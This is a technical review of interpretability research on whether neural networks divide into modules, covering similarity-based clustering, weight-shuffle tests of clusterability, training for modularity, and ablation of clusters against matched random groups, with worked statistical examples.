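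Two of the same researchers then studied single units. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained one image classifier on each of three datasets and zeroed neurons and convolutional channels one at a time. They mapped each network so that units with similar activity lay close together, then coloured the map separately by how active each unit was, how selectively it responded to one class of image, and how selectively its removal reduced accuracy on one class. The three colourings highlighted different regions, though the researchers judged this by eye, without a null model. They concluded that no single metric describes what a unit does. Two years later, Lange and colleagues examined the disagreement between such metrics more systematically.

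### Similar causes and similar effects

Lange and colleagues distinguish between upstream similarity, which is how alike units are in what drives them, and downstream similarity, which is how alike they are in their effect on the output. They use two measures of each.

| Measure | Kind | Two units are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | upstream | their activity varies together from image to image |
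| Input sensitivity | upstream | changes to the same pixels affect both |
| Output sensitivity | downstream | small changes to either move the ten outputs in the same pattern |
| Loss Hessian | downstream | the effect of one on the loss depends on the value of the other |

The first measure is the covariance of two units' activity. For the two sensitivity measures, Lange and colleagues take a list of gradients for each unit (one per pixel or one per output), compute the dot product of the two lists and average it over the images. The Hessian measure is the average of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the loss and hᵢ and hⱼ are the two units' activities. Lange and colleagues take the absolute value of all four measures. Each also has a normalised version, Sᵢⱼ/√(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), which keeps a few very active units from dominating, so there are eight measures in total.

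Nobody removes a unit in this study, but the Hessian has a direct connection to ablation. For small changes,

damage from removing both − damage from removing each alone ≈ hᵢ hⱼ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ

where "removing" means setting to zero. The measure therefore estimates, up to the size of the activities, whether two ablations interact. For large changes the approximation can be poor. The absolute value also makes these clusters unlike those of the robot study. Two units that push the outputs in exactly opposite directions count as similar here, while k-means on effect profiles would put them far apart.

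The similarities within a layer then serve as link weights in a graph, and Lange and colleagues look for the grouping with the highest Q. Trying every grouping would take far too long, so their program first splits the layer in two repeatedly, keeping a split only if it raises Q. It then moves randomly chosen units between clusters, sometimes accepting a slightly lower Q to find a better grouping later. The search also determines the number of clusters, which was rarely above six for a layer of 64 units.

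Lange and colleagues say it is not obvious that the random-partner baseline built into Q suits similarities, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. Links in a random graph are independent of each other, but if one unit's activity closely follows that of two others, those two must also be similar to each other. A layer can therefore score above this baseline without having any separate groups.

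Lange and colleagues trained fully connected classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The basic version had two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained it 270 times, with nine seeds for each of 30 settings, and kept the 249 networks that classified at least 80% of the test images correctly. The settings varied three methods for keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely. L2 penalises the squares of the weights, with strengths from 0.00001 to 0.1, and L1 penalises their absolute values, with strengths from 0.00001 to 0.01. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at every training step, here between 5% and 70%. They also trained a wider network, with two layers of 256 units, and a deeper one, with five layers of 64, each with 15 settings and three seeds.

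For comparison, Lange and colleagues ran the whole analysis, with the same images and clustering procedure, on 100 untrained networks of each architecture. They made no shuffled versions of the trained networks, which would have kept the sizes of the trained weights. So when a trained network has a higher Q than the untrained ones, training has raised Q, but possibly just by making some weights much larger than others.

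The untrained networks had about as many clusters as the trained ones, usually between two and six. Lange and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST images, but the search procedure could also be responsible, since it was the same in both cases. Either way, the networks had not learned the number of clusters, which is a reason to be careful with the robot's six types.

### Dropout and the modularity score

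Dropout raised Q more than either of the other methods. Before running the experiments, Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower Q, because a network that keeps losing random units should spread each function over many of them. The increase was largest for the upstream measures. It was much smaller in the wide networks and, for the upstream measures, even larger in the deep ones.

The number of clusters hardly changed as Q rose. Lange and colleagues infer that dropout turns the units within a cluster into near-copies of one another, so that one can fill in when another is dropped. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout makes networks easier to cluster by their weights. Near-copies cluster well but all do the same job, and Lange and colleagues say plainly that this has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module.

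Copies also complicate ablation studies. Removing one of ten copies may do almost no damage, so single-unit ablation could make the members of the tightest clusters look unimportant. Removing the whole cluster would be far more informative.

### When the groupings disagree

For each layer of each network, Lange and colleagues compared the eight groupings using a similarity score between 0 and 1. On average, the upstream measures agreed well with one another, as did the downstream measures, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. The scores are shown only as colours, without numbers, so the size of the gap is hard to state, though Lange and colleagues call it "striking". The pattern was the same in the wide and deep networks.

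Some settings differed from the average. With weak regularisation (any of the three methods at a low strength), even the upstream measures agreed poorly with one another. With a strong L1 penalty, upstream clusters agreed moderately with some of the downstream ones. Training created most of the agreement among upstream measures and slightly increased agreement between upstream and downstream measures. Much of the agreement among downstream measures existed before training.

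That last result has a mathematical explanation. In a network of this type with the usual classification loss, the Hessian is built from the same output gradients as the output sensitivity, weighted by the probabilities the network gives to the ten digits. An untrained network gives every digit about the same probability, so the two measures nearly coincide. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that two independent methods found the same thing.

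The two kinds of measure could also have disagreed because, as Good and colleagues showed, many quite different groupings can have almost the highest Q. Two searches may therefore return different answers even when the underlying similarities are alike. After a reviewer raised this point, Lange and colleagues took the clusters from one measure, computed their Q on the similarities from another, did the same in the other direction and averaged the two values. If the groupings were interchangeable, each would score well on the other's similarities. The results followed the same pattern as before, so the two kinds of measure do seem to pick up different things.

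There may be a single correct grouping that one kind of measure misses. One argument against the upstream measures is that a module should have a function, and units can share an input without sharing a function. But the downstream measures also have limits. Gradients describe the effects of small changes, while ablation is a large change. The Hessian also shrinks towards zero on inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, so in an accurate classifier it mostly reflects the few digits that are hard to read.

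The other reading is that both groupings are correct. Suppose a layer has four units. Units 1 and 2 respond to loops, and units 3 and 4 to straight strokes. Units 1 and 3 raise the output for "9", and units 2 and 4 raise the output for "4". Grouping the units by input gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while grouping them by output gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both groupings are correct, yet their ARI is −0.5, worse than chance. They describe different properties of the same units, so it makes no sense to ask which one shows the real modules.

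The data from Lange and colleagues don't show which of these readings is right, and they also fit a third, that the layers have no modules and each measure divides a continuous range at a different point. Lange and colleagues say it is unclear whether MNIST has a meaningful modular solution, and they think it plausible that the two kinds of similarity would agree better in larger models with more structured tasks. They had nine seeds for every setting of the basic network but never compared clusters between networks, so nobody knows which groupings would reappear after retraining. They also didn't ablate whole clusters of either kind against matched random controls, which would have shown which grouping better predicts damage.

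The second reading seems the most natural for units with several inputs and several outputs, so a claim to have found modules is incomplete unless it states the measure of similarity. Evidence that units respond to the same inputs does not show that removing them does the same damage, or vice versa. Xu (2026) groups attention heads in language models by the inputs they focus on, then tests the groups by ablation. The results from the small classifiers give no reason to assume that such groups will pass that test.

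## Shuffling the weights of image classifiers

Daniel Filan and colleagues compared trained image classifiers with copies whose weights had been shuffled, a comparison missing from the study by Lange and colleagues. They reported the results in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* and its 2021 replacement, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*.

Filan and colleagues formed their clusters from the weights alone, without ablating anything or running the network on images. The weights still matter for ablation, because removing a neuron can affect the rest of the network only through its connections. Ablating a cluster with only weak links to the rest should leave the other clusters working much as before. But if half of a cluster's link weight leads outside it, ablating it will disturb the others too, and the damage will be harder to attribute to the cluster itself.

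### The normalised cut

Filan and colleagues treat the network as a graph in which every neuron is a point, including the input pixels and the outputs. Neurons in adjacent layers have a link, whose weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. A good division of this graph has a low normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over clusters of [ link weight leaving the cluster / total link weight of its neurons ]

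The denominator adds up the links of each neuron in the cluster, so a link between two members counts twice.

Suppose neurons A and B feed neurons C and D. The links A–C and B–D have a weight of 5, and the links A–D and B–C have a weight of 1. Each neuron has a total link weight of 6, so a cluster of two neurons has 12. With the clusters {A, C} and {B, D}, links with a total weight of 2 leave each cluster, so the n-cut is 2/12 + 2/12, or 0.33. With {A, D} and {B, C}, the n-cut is 10/12 + 10/12, or 1.67. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's link weight that leads outside it, which is one sixth for the better division.

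Trying every division of a real network would take far too long, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering. This algorithm gives each neuron a number as close as possible to the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. Giving every neuron the same number achieves this exactly but doesn't separate the neurons, so the algorithm also looks for the next-best solutions. In the example, the next best gives +1 to A and C and −1 to B and D. The weighted average of A's neighbours is then (5 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/6, or 0.67 times A's own number, and the ratio is the same for the other three neurons. These solutions are eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian matrix, and the eigenvalue (here 1 − 0.67, or 0.33) is the fraction by which the neighbours' average falls short of the neuron's own number. To find k clusters, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which give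 every neuron k coordinates, and runs k-means on those coordinates.

### Two ways to shuffle

Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer many times and cluster each shuffled network from scratch. They then count how often a shuffled network's n-cut is as low as the trained network's.

There are six ways to place two 5s and two 1s in the small example. In two of them, the strong links share no neuron, and the best n-cut is 0.33, as before. In the other four, both strong links belong to the same neuron, and the best n-cut is 1.09. A third of the shuffles tie with the original, so a network this small can never pass the test. Each shuffled network also needs new clusters. If the strong links move to A–D and B–C, the old clusters have an n-cut of 1.67, although the shuffled network is just as easy to divide as the original.

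In a pruned network, where the researchers have set the weakest weights to zero, the plain shuffle changes both which connections exist and which of them are strong. A stricter version moves only the non-zero weights, so the pattern of connections stays the same. If pruning had removed the two weak links in the example, the n-cut would be zero, lower than in most plain shuffles. But the stricter shuffle could only swap the two remaining weights, which would always leave the n-cut at zero, so the pattern of connections would completely explain the clusters.

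Researchers still use the plain shuffle to test for other kinds of structure. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) uses random permutations of the weight matrix as the baseline for a measure of how tightly neurons cluster. In *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), the weights are concentrated in a few wave frequencies, and shuffling them destroyed this structure. The paper says this "rigorously proves" that the weights are aligned with those waves, but a plain shuffle can only rule out the weight distribution as the explanation.

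### Results on small images

The 2020 experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles, converted to greyscale). Filan and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset, pruned 90% of the weights during a second phase of training, and compared each network with 320 shuffles, using four clusters. They then repeated the experiment with dropout. The table gives the number of networks, out of ten, that had a lower n-cut than every shuffle.

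| Dataset | Dropout | Beat every plain shuffle | Beat every non-zero shuffle | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, plain shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 7 | 7 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | yes | 10 | 9 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 10 | 0 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 10 | 7 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 1 | 0 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 9 | 2 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

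Without dropout, the result depends heavily on the dataset. Every Fashion-MNIST network passed the plain test, but only one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks did. Five of the other nine were less clusterable than all their shuffles, as all ten had been before pruning. Training can therefore spread strong connections more evenly than chance would. Dropout lowered the n-cut on every dataset, much as it raised Q in the networks Lange and colleagues studied.

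The Fashion-MNIST results are weaker under the stricter test. The main text of *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* says that "in all cases" the networks are more clusterable than their connections alone would predict, but it bases this on a few representative networks. In the full results, none of the ten Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout was more clusterable than all of its non-zero shuffles. The strengths of the connections still seem to have some effect, though it is too weak to establish in any one network. All ten networks had p-values of about 0.25 or less, which would happen by chance about once in a million times.

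With dropout, both the pattern of connections and their strengths contribute to the lower n-cut. On MNIST, the average n-cut is 2.04 for plain shuffles, 1.90 for non-zero shuffles and 1.84 for the trained networks, so the pattern accounts for about two thirds of the difference between plain shuffles and trained networks. Without dropout, the MNIST patterns were slightly harder to divide than random ones, but the strengths compensated for this.

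Every p-value for an individual network corresponds to a count of shuffles that is an exact multiple of ten. For example, 0.034 is (10 + 1)/(320 + 1), and 0.065 is (20 + 1)/(320 + 1). This would be extremely unlikely with 320 independent shuffles. The program most likely produced 32 different shuffles and counted each one ten times, which would make the smallest possible p-value 1/33, or 0.03, rather than 0.003. The counts in the main text came from a separate set of shuffles, which may have had the same problem. The result of the plain test on Fashion-MNIST would still hold, because those networks had n-cuts roughly 3 to 10 standard deviations below the average of their shuffles.

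### The number of clusters and the networks left out

Using seven or ten clusters gave much the same results as using four, but using two nearly reversed them. With two clusters, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network beat all its shuffles, while nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks did, with or without dropout. Filan and colleagues suggest that their findings hold as long as the number of clusters is not too small.

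The networks' layered structure probably explains the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results. If all the surviving weights had about the same size, cutting the network between its first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, close to the averages of 0.333 for the MNIST networks and 0.330 for their shuffles. A cut between whole layers depends only on the total weight in each layer, which shuffling within layers doesn't change. So if the best division into two follows the layers, the trained network and its shuffles will have the same n-cut, whatever other structure training has produced.

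The 2021 version used twelve clusters. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) instead chooses the number of modules from the network's eigenvalues, by sorting them from smallest to largest and counting those before the largest gap. In the four-neuron example the eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.67 and 2, so the rule correctly gives two modules. But every list of eigenvalues has a largest gap, including one from a shuffled network, so the rule cannot show that there are any modules.

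The 2021 version also reduced the number of shuffles to 50 for small networks and 100 for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Filan and colleagues retrained some networks because their n-cut was close to zero. An n-cut that low requires almost no link weight between clusters, which can happen when pruning disconnects small groups of neurons from the rest. Leaving out such networks keeps a few broken graphs from dominating the averages, but it also removes the networks with the best n-cut scores, so the results describe only the networks that were kept. For a fair comparison, shuffled networks with an n-cut near zero would need to be replaced too.

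### Random labels and paired images

Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels to test whether clusters form because a task has separate parts or merely because the network has learned something. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and after pruning, none of the 20 had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. With 3,000 images and no dropout, the networks memorised every label. All ten then had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, and their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. When dropout was added, the networks failed to memorise the labels, and only three of ten had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles.

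Clusterability therefore depends on whether the network fits its training data. This is a serious problem for treating the clusters as functional modules. Random labels have no sub-tasks for a network to divide among its parts, yet networks that memorised them formed clusters as distinct as those in networks trained on real pictures of clothing.

Filan and colleagues originally expected clusters to form when different regions of a network handle different kinds of input, but their two experiments give this at most weak support. In 2020 they mixed datasets. Networks trained on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 had lower n-cuts than networks trained on either one, but for most mixtures that included simple pictures of lines, the n-cut fell between those for the two datasets alone. In 2021 they gave networks pairs of images, with control networks receiving pairs of the same thing. When the two images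 were side by side, networks given different images were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions than the controls were, but their n-cuts were no lower than the controls'. When the images were stacked, the networks given different images did somewhat better than the controls on both measures.

### More clusterable than chance, but not very modular

The side-by-side result is possible because there are two kinds of clusterability. Absolute clusterability is the network's n-cut, and relative clusterability is how far that n-cut falls below the n-cuts of the shuffled networks.

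With four clusters, the average n-cut of 1.88 for Fashion-MNIST means that 47% of a typical cluster's link weight leads outside it. The figure is 50% for the shuffled networks and about 58% to 61% for untrained, unpruned networks. It would be about 75% for random groups with equal link weight. Most of the improvement over random groups therefore also appears in shuffled networks, and training adds about three percentage points. Filan and colleagues likewise describe their trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense" even though many are more clusterable than chance.

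The absolute figure matters more for an ablation study, because a network can cluster better than every shuffled version of itself and still have clusters that send almost half their link weight to the rest of the network. Removing one of those clusters will change the inputs of many neurons outside it.

Two years later, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), by several of the same researchers, described image classifiers up to ImageNet scale as "often highly clusterable". Depth complicates such comparisons, because a deep network can have a low n-cut just by being divided into blocks of layers. In the 2021 experiments, ResNets, whose connections allow signals to skip layers, had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions by a much larger margin than ordinary networks did. Other large convolutional networks also had lower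 n-cuts than their shuffled versions, but by no larger a margin than most small ones, so their shape probably explains any advantage they had in absolute n-cut.

### Training networks to have clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, are more pessimistic about ordinary networks. They adapted spectral clustering to work on one layer at a time, grouping the neurons on its input and output sides, and measured the share of squared weight inside clusters:

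C = squared weight inside clusters / total squared weight

For a CIFAR-10 network with two clusters, Golechha and colleagues report a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for 1/k, which they call random clusterability. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, C was 0.60 with two clusters and 0.24 with four, slightly below 1/k (0.25). They conclude that the clusters of ordinary networks are highly "enmeshed".

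The comparison with 1/k is much weaker than a shuffle test. It assumes clusters of equal size, but if one of two clusters contained 72% of the neurons on each side, random weights would also give a C of about 0.6. It also ignores the fact that the algorithm searches for good clusters and would find some in shuffled weights too.

C may also understate modularity. The published algorithm clusters the input and output neurons in separate k-means runs and has no step for matching input clusters to output clusters. In the four-neuron example, C is 0.96 if the clusters are paired correctly and 0.04 if they are swapped. Unless the program pairs them in some other way, even a clearly modular layer could score close to 1/k on average. The low values are therefore uncertain evidence that ordinary networks lack clusters.

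Golechha and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards a high C. They fixed the clusters in advance as equal blocks of adjacent neurons. Two passes through the fine-tuning data raised C from 0.24 to 0.97 for Pythia-70m with four clusters. A network can evidently form clusters along almost any boundary if training rewards it.

Separating the clusters made the network's circuits smaller. For each CIFAR-10 label, Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that did not contribute to recognising it and counted the remaining parameters. Networks trained without the extra term kept 61% more parameters on average. The links between clusters made up less than 0.4% of all parameters, so removing them cannot by itself explain the difference.

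But the clusters did not become more specialised. On CIFAR-10, switching off one cluster could ruin accuracy on trucks while another cluster mattered for ships, but blocks of neurons in the ordinary networks specialised in the same way. In a version of the language model Gemma fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters showed hardly any specialisation by topic, with or without the extra term. The evidence from GPT-2 is hard to use because the main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether single clusters in the modular version can usually predict the answer alone.

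## Ablating clusters and random groups of neurons in image classifiers

Weight shuffles can show that a network divides into clusters more easily than expected by chance, but not that the clusters do anything, so many of the same researchers then ablated the clusters. In *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), an earlier version of *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Casper and colleagues compared each group of neurons with random groups of the same size from the same layer. The networks they tested are now old, but researchers working on language models, including Xu and Li and Subramani, still use matched random groups in much the same way.

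### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues start from an ideal modular network. Each sub-task is necessary for good performance, only one group of neurons performs it, and that group does nothing else. Removing a group from such a network should therefore hurt performance, a property they call importance. The group's neurons should also respond to the same input features, which they call coherence.

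They measure importance as the accuracy on test images before ablation minus the accuracy after it. For coherence they use three measures:

- The visualisation score. A program adjusts an image until it drives the whole group as strongly as possible, and the score is the total strength of the response. If the neurons look for similar things, one image can excite them all.
- The network's uncertainty about the class of that image, measured as entropy. Low uncertainty suggests that the group is tied to a particular class.
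- The class range, which is the accuracy lost on the class that suffers most from ablation minus the accuracy lost on the class that suffers least.

The networks ranged from small classifiers of handwritten digits to large ones trained on ImageNet. Hod and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide the smaller networks into 16 clusters and the ImageNet ones into 32. They linked neurons either by the size of the weights between them or by the squared correlation of their activity across images. With each type of link, they clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time, which gave four partitioning methods.

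A cluster from the whole network can span many layers, and neurons in early and late layers compute very different things. Hod and colleagues therefore split each cluster into subclusters by layer. They skipped subclusters that had only one neuron or filled an entire layer, and compared each of the others with 19 random groups.

### From ranks to a p-value

With 19 random groups, a subcluster can take any of 20 places in the ranking. If b of the random groups did more damage, its percentile is

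p = (b + 0.5) / 20

The values range from 0.025 for a subcluster whose ablation did the most damage to 0.975 for one whose ablation did the least. Each is half a rank lower than the permutation p-value, so the values are centred on 0.5.

A single subcluster can't provide much evidence with so few controls, so Hod and colleagues combine all n subclusters in a network. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a dissertation that restates the work, defines the Fisher statistic as the average of −ln p:

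F = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If p were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average of −ln p would be exactly 1. With only the 20 equally likely values 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975, it is 0.98. Almost all of the difference comes from the lowest value, 0.025, where −ln p is 3.69, compared with an average of 4.00 between 0 and 0.05. Subclusters that are no different from random groups should therefore give an F of about 0.98, and an unusually large number of important subclusters should raise it.

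Hod and colleagues turn F into a p-value by multiplying it by 2n and comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. When p is uniform, −ln p exceeds any t ≥ 0 with probability e⁻ᵗ, so −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and the sum over n independent subclusters has 2n. The test is slightly conservative because the 20 possible values of −ln p average 0.98 rather than 1 and never exceed 3.69.

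Suppose a network has five subclusters, and that for each of them the random groups lose 1 percentage point of accuracy on average.

| Subcluster | Random groups that did more damage | p | −ln p | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.025 | 3.69 | 1.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.025 | 3.69 | 1.3 |
| C | 2 | 0.125 | 2.08 | 1.2 |
| D | 16 | 0.825 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| E | 19 | 0.975 | 0.03 | 0.0 |

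F is 1.93, so ten times F is 19.3. A chi-squared variable with 10 degrees of freedom exceeds that value 3.6% of the time, so the result is significant at the 5% level, even though two of the five subclusters did less damage than most random groups.

Hod and colleagues trained five copies of each smaller network, which gives five p-values per experiment. They average these and use the Bates distribution to calculate the probability that the mean of five uniform random numbers would be that low. For an average a of 0.2 or less, this probability is (5a)⁵/120, so an average of 0.2 gives a combined p-value of 0.008. One extreme network has little influence on the result. If four networks had p-values of 0.5 and the fifth had one of 10⁻¹⁰, the Bates method would give about 0.2, while Fisher's method would give about 10⁻⁷. This step did not apply to the ImageNet models because each had only one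 trained copy.

The last step uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for the number of experiments by limiting the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position times 0.05/m, and counts that one and all those before it as significant. The main results include 80 p-values, of which 40 passed, so the threshold was 40 × 0.05/80, or 0.025. The procedure assumes that the experiments are independent, but these are not, because the same networks went through all four partitioning methods. That could matter for a p-value of 0.02 but hardly for one of 10⁻²⁰.

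### The effect measure and the results for importance

F depends only on ranks, so Hod and colleagues also report an effect measure. For a subcluster that loses x, whose random groups lose μ on average, it is

2x / (x + μ)

averaged over all subclusters. It runs from 0 to 2, and they read a value above 1 as more importance than a random group. A value of 1.05 corresponds to about 10% more damage. In the example, the five values are 1.13, 1.13, 1.09, 0.33 and 0, with an average of 0.74. By this measure the typical subcluster is less important than a random group, although F is significantly high.

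The same conflict appears in the real results. The table below gives F and then the effect measure for accuracy lost, using the figures in Filan.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activity, whole network | Activity, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 2.05 / 1.06 | 1.46 / 0.88 | 1.69 / 0.93 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 1.10 / 0.81 | 1.73 / 1.08 | 1.46 / 0.94 |
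| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.15 / 0.81 | 1.40 / 0.93 | 1.56 / 0.96 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 2.15 / 1.17 | 1.89 / 1.13 | 1.66 / 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.29 / 0.97 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 1.31 / 0.98 |

F was significantly high in 19 of the 20 cases; the exception was the small convolutional network clustered by weights within layers. But in 12 of those 19 cases, the effect measure was below 1. Only VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, had effect measures above 1 with all four methods.

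The number of clusters made little difference to F. With 8, 12 or 16 clusters in the CIFAR-10 network, three of the methods gave values between 1.40 and 1.85, and clustering by weights within layers gave values close to 1. The effect measure was more sensitive to the number of clusters. For clusters based on activity within layers, it fell from 1.05 with 8 clusters to 0.96 with 16.

Hod and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any partitioning method. This surprised them, because clustering by weights uses no information about how the network behaves on images. The p-values don't reliably show which method works best, because they also depend on the number of subclusters. For VGG-16, clustering the whole network by weights gave an F of 2.54 and a p-value of 3 × 10⁻²³, while clustering by layer gave a lower F, 2.15, but a much smaller p-value, 2 × 10⁻⁵⁷. Those values imply about 80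 subclusters for the whole network and 330 for clustering by layer. A tiny p-value also doesn't identify which subclusters are modules, since about 16 of 330 ordinary groups would score higher than all their controls by chance.

### Why the average subcluster can look ordinary

Hod and colleagues explain the conflict by saying that the clustering found some important subclusters, but the typical one was unremarkable. They count this as a success for the method, but a grouping can produce the same pattern without finding any modules.

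Suppose that in a layer of 40 neurons, removing each of 20 strong neurons lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, removing the other 20 has no effect, and the losses add up. A clustering algorithm happens to put the strong neurons into two groups of ten and the weak ones into two more. Removing these four groups lowers accuracy by 1, 1, 0 and 0 points, while removing a random group of ten lowers it by 0.5 on average. Practically every random group lowers accuracy by less than the strong groups and more than the weak ones, so F is (3.69 + 3.69 + 0.03 + 0.03)/4, or 1.86. That is higher than most of the values in the table, and the effect measure is 0.67, even though the algorithm has only sorted the neurons by strength.

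The average loss of the four groups is 0.5 points, the same as for the random groups. If a group's loss is the sum of its neurons' losses, this is true of any division into groups of equal size, because each neuron is counted once whichever group it is in. A clustering algorithm therefore can't make the average group more important than a random one. It can only concentrate the important neurons in some groups, which makes the other groups less important.

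The effect measure lowers the average further. If one group loses 0.5 points and another loses 1.5, against a random average μ of 1, their values are 0.67 and 1.2, which average 0.93. A loss below μ lowers the value more than a loss the same distance above μ raises it, so random groups compared with their own average would also average below 1. The values of 0.93 to 0.98 for ResNet-18 are therefore not good evidence that its subclusters were less important than random groups. The effect measure of the random groups themselves would be a better reference point than 1.

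An effect measure above 1, as in VGG-16, needs another explanation. Its highest value, 1.21, corresponds to about 50% more damage than random groups. Removing a group's neurons together may do more damage than the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. This would happen if the neurons could substitute for one another, and it would be better evidence that they belong together. Unequal group sizes could also explain the result. Each subcluster counts once regardless of size, so if the strong neurons form many small groups and the weak ones a few large groups, most groups will do more damage than their controls. Comparing the loss from ablating each subcluster as a whole with the sum of the losses from ablating its neurons one at a time would distinguish these two explanations.

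### Shared features but not shared classes

The two class-based measures rarely showed that subclusters were more coherent than random groups. The class range was significantly high in only 2 of 20 cases, both for the CIFAR-10 network clustered by weights. In those two cases, the effect measures were 0.41 and 0.69, so most subclusters probably had a narrower range than random groups. In VGG-16, F for the class range was 0.49 to 0.70, well below 0.98. Ablating its subclusters did more damage overall than ablating random groups, but spread that damage more evenly across the classes. Entropy was significantly low in 4 of 20 cases.

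This is evidence against one group handling cats and another handling trucks, but not against modules in general, since a group that detects edges or fur would matter for many classes at once. The class range is also a crude measure because it depends on only the two most extreme of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The visualisation score gave better results, which were significant in 15 of 20 cases. The table again lists F, then the effect measure. These tests use VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, instead of ResNet-18.

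| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activity, whole network | Activity, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.32 / 1.00 | 1.21 / 1.02 | 1.34 / 1.02 | 1.36 / 1.03 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10 / 1.00 | 1.02 / 1.00 | 1.09 / 0.93 | 1.05 / 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.01 | 2.34 / 1.33 | 2.67 / 1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 / 1.04 | 1.90 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.07 | 1.85 / 1.06 |
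| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 / 1.06 | 2.23 / 1.10 | 1.87 / 1.05 | 2.01 / 1.08 |

Hod and colleagues call this result reliable, though none of the four methods worked on the small convolutional network. Most effects are also modest. A value of 1.10 means an image could drive a subcluster about 20% more strongly than a random group. The exception is the CIFAR-10 network clustered by activity, where the response was about twice as strong as a random group's.

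That exception is partly a result of the method. Clustering by activity groups neurons that the same images tend to push away from their usual levels, and the visualisation score then measures whether one image can push them all at once. The ImageNet results for clusters based on weights are more informative, because those clusters were formed without images.

Hod and colleagues also give an example in which the sub-tasks are known. They trained networks on pairs of half-width digits placed side by side, with the last digit of their sum as the label, so a network has to use both halves of the image. When they plotted which pixels each first-layer subcluster responded to, almost all responded more strongly to one half, and did so much more clearly than random groups did. The clustering can therefore find a real division of labour. But this was an easy case, since first-layer neurons connect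 directly to the pixels, and the researchers judged the result by eye.

### What matching by size and layer leaves out

Random groups matched by size and layer can still differ from a subcluster in other respects that affect the results.

Weight strength is one of them. Clustering by weights can easily separate strongly connected neurons from weakly connected ones, as in the 40-neuron example. The CIFAR-10 network was trained with a penalty on large weights, so some of its neurons may contribute almost nothing. If the algorithm put these neurons in their own groups, ablating those groups would do little damage, which may be why this network has the lowest effect measure for importance, 0.68.

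Average activity matters because Hod and colleagues ablate by setting weights to zero. Replacing a neuron's output with zero is a bigger change if the output is usually large, so a group of highly active neurons could look important because the replacement value itself does damage, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

The visualisation score has a similar problem with scale. Filan points out, in discussing how to train clusterable networks, that one can multiply all the inputs to a neuron of the usual type by a constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant without changing what the network computes. If the constant is 10, the neuron's contribution to the visualisation score becomes ten times as large on the same image. A subcluster can score higher than random groups just because its neurons work on a larger scale. Ablation does not have this problem, because its effect depends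 only on what the network computes.

Near-copies are harder to deal with because they tend to fall in the same cluster, respond to the same image and do more damage when removed together. Hod and colleagues offer two reasons to think copies do not explain all of the results. First, clustering by activity should find copies more easily than clustering by weights, yet it did not reliably produce more important or coherent groups. Second, dropout and the penalty on large weights should both encourage redundancy, but they trained CIFAR-10 networks without either and report more importance and coherence in many cases.

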